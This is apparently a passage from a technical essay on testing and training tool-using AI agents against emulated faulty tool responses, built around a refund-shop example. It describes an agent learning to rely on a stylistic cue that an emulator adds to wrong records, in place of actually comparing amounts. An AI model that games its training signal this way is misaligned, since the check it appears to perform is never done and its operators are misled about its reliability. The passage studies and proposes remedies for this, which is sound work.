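The first test, done before any training, checks the responses for cues. The developer collects correct and silently wrong records for the same calls and replaces every amount, name and order number with a placeholder. The developer then tests whether a simple classifier can identify the wrong records from length, punctuation and phrasing. If the style doesn't reveal which records are wrong, the classifier's accuracy on an equal mix of new examples should be close to 50%. With 400 test records, it would rarely exceed 55% by chance. In the refund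 shop, a classifier that used only the extra sentence would reach 92.5%, the average of 90% and 95%.

This works for silent faults because a wrong record should look exactly like a correct one. A timeout is supposed to look different, so the developer should compare emulated timeouts with real ones. Scoring style separately from content also helps. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does this with a rubric that rates simulated tool responses on format, verifiable facts, consistency with earlier calls, and realism, including whether error messages follow the tool's usual style.

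A classifier may find a cue that the agent ignores, so the second test measures the agent's behaviour. The developer changes the wording but not the stored state or the fault. In the refund shop, the developer adds the extra sentence to half of the correct records and half of the wrong ones. The table shows how often, in percent, two agents would call `get_payment` if customers misremember 5% of the amounts they mention.

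| Record | Agent that relies on the sentence | Agent that compares amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount, with the sentence | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong amount, without it | 0 | 60 |
| Correct amount, with the sentence | 100 | 3 |
| Correct amount, without it | 0 | 3 |

The developer should keep everything else about how the response reaches the agent the same. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents answered 158 chemistry questions using a simulator with exactly reproducible results. Agents that had to open the simulator's report themselves computed the correct value about as often as agents that received the report directly, but they gave that value as their answer less often.

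In the third test, an emulator from a different model family writes the responses for the same fault plans. If the agent catches 90% of wrong records with the emulator it trained on but 40% with the new one, it has learned something specific to the first emulator. Equal scores are less informative, since the two emulators could have the same habit.

The final test uses executable or live tools, with no language model writing the responses. For refunds, a test account lets the developer inject faults without paying real customers. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) made a similar check on one tool. It replaced a sandbox tool for calculating distances with a live driving-distance service, then retrained and retested its agents. Errors, empty results and altered values had effects that followed the same trends. This is reassuring about that sandbox, but the retrained agents had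 trained on the live service's responses, so the check doesn't measure how well an agent copes when responses stop following the style it trained on.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to have the same model write both correct and faulty responses, with nothing in its input to show which are faulty. In the hybrid design described earlier, the emulator receives 38.00 as the content to write and no sign that the amount is false, so nothing prompts it to add an explanation only to wrong records. It may still add one if the amount looks odd, for example when the rest of the record implies a price of 48.00. The program that compares the fields would miss an added remark, so it should also reject any text the schema doesn't allow.

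Cleaning up the emulator's output, as *PhGPO* does, removes another set of cues but not habits in the content, such as lists that always have three to five items. Cleanup is also risky for tools that return free text, because a support note may contain a real explanation the agent needs.

For explicit faults, the harness can insert values into error messages recorded from the real service. This avoids the generic messages that Wang and colleagues found in a simulator built from documentation. However, the agent may memorise the messages if there are only a few, and the service may change its wording after training. The recorded set also needs to include the service's vague and unhelpful errors.

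Telling the emulator to behave more realistically is easier but less dependable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings about real customers and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features of the model's behaviour became more like people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Making one part of a conversation realistic may not be enough either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports that a more realistic first user message did not make whole audits more realistic.

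Repeated criticism worked better for Ahlqvist and colleagues, but it made the audits drift from their intended scenarios. The problem was worst with GPT-5.5, which took the specific goal into account in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. If a fault emulator's responses were refined in the same way, a revision might remove the fault to make the response more realistic, so the harness would have to check that the fault was still there after every revision.

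Using several emulators dilutes habits that only one of them has. If one of three emulators adds the extra sentence to 90% of its wrong records and the others never do, the sentence appears in only 30% of wrong records in training. The agent can catch twice as many by using the customer's figure, so it has less reason to rely on the sentence. It could still learn to recognise that emulator by its style and rely on the sentence only in that emulator's records.

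If all three emulators add the sentence, mixing them changes nothing. For emulator $m$, let $b_m$ be the difference between how often a cue appears in faulty and in clean responses. It consists of a part $b$ that all the emulators share and a part $e_m$ of its own. With $M$ emulators used equally, the average difference is

$$\bar{b} = b + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e_m.$$

As the developer adds emulators, their individual quirks tend to cancel out, but $b$ stays the same.

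Different emulators probably share some habits, because language models learn from much of the same public text and their developers train them to be clear and helpful. Some emulators, including *GTM* and the one that Yue and colleagues trained for ToolEnv, also learn at least partly from other models' output. A developer who gives every emulator the same prompt adds another common influence. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found similar broad gaps between simulated and real customers across all 31 models, including models from different companies.

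Real tool responses are the best protection against a shared habit. *GTM* trains the agent on emulated responses as a warm-up, then switches to the real tool. The refund shop's developer could similarly start with emulated records and then switch to executable tools, with a program changing the amounts. An agent that relies on the extra sentence would then catch no wrong records, and reward would again depend on comparing amounts. The switch has to come while the agent still occasionally compares amounts, because GRPO can't reinforce a check that appears in none of the agent's attempts.
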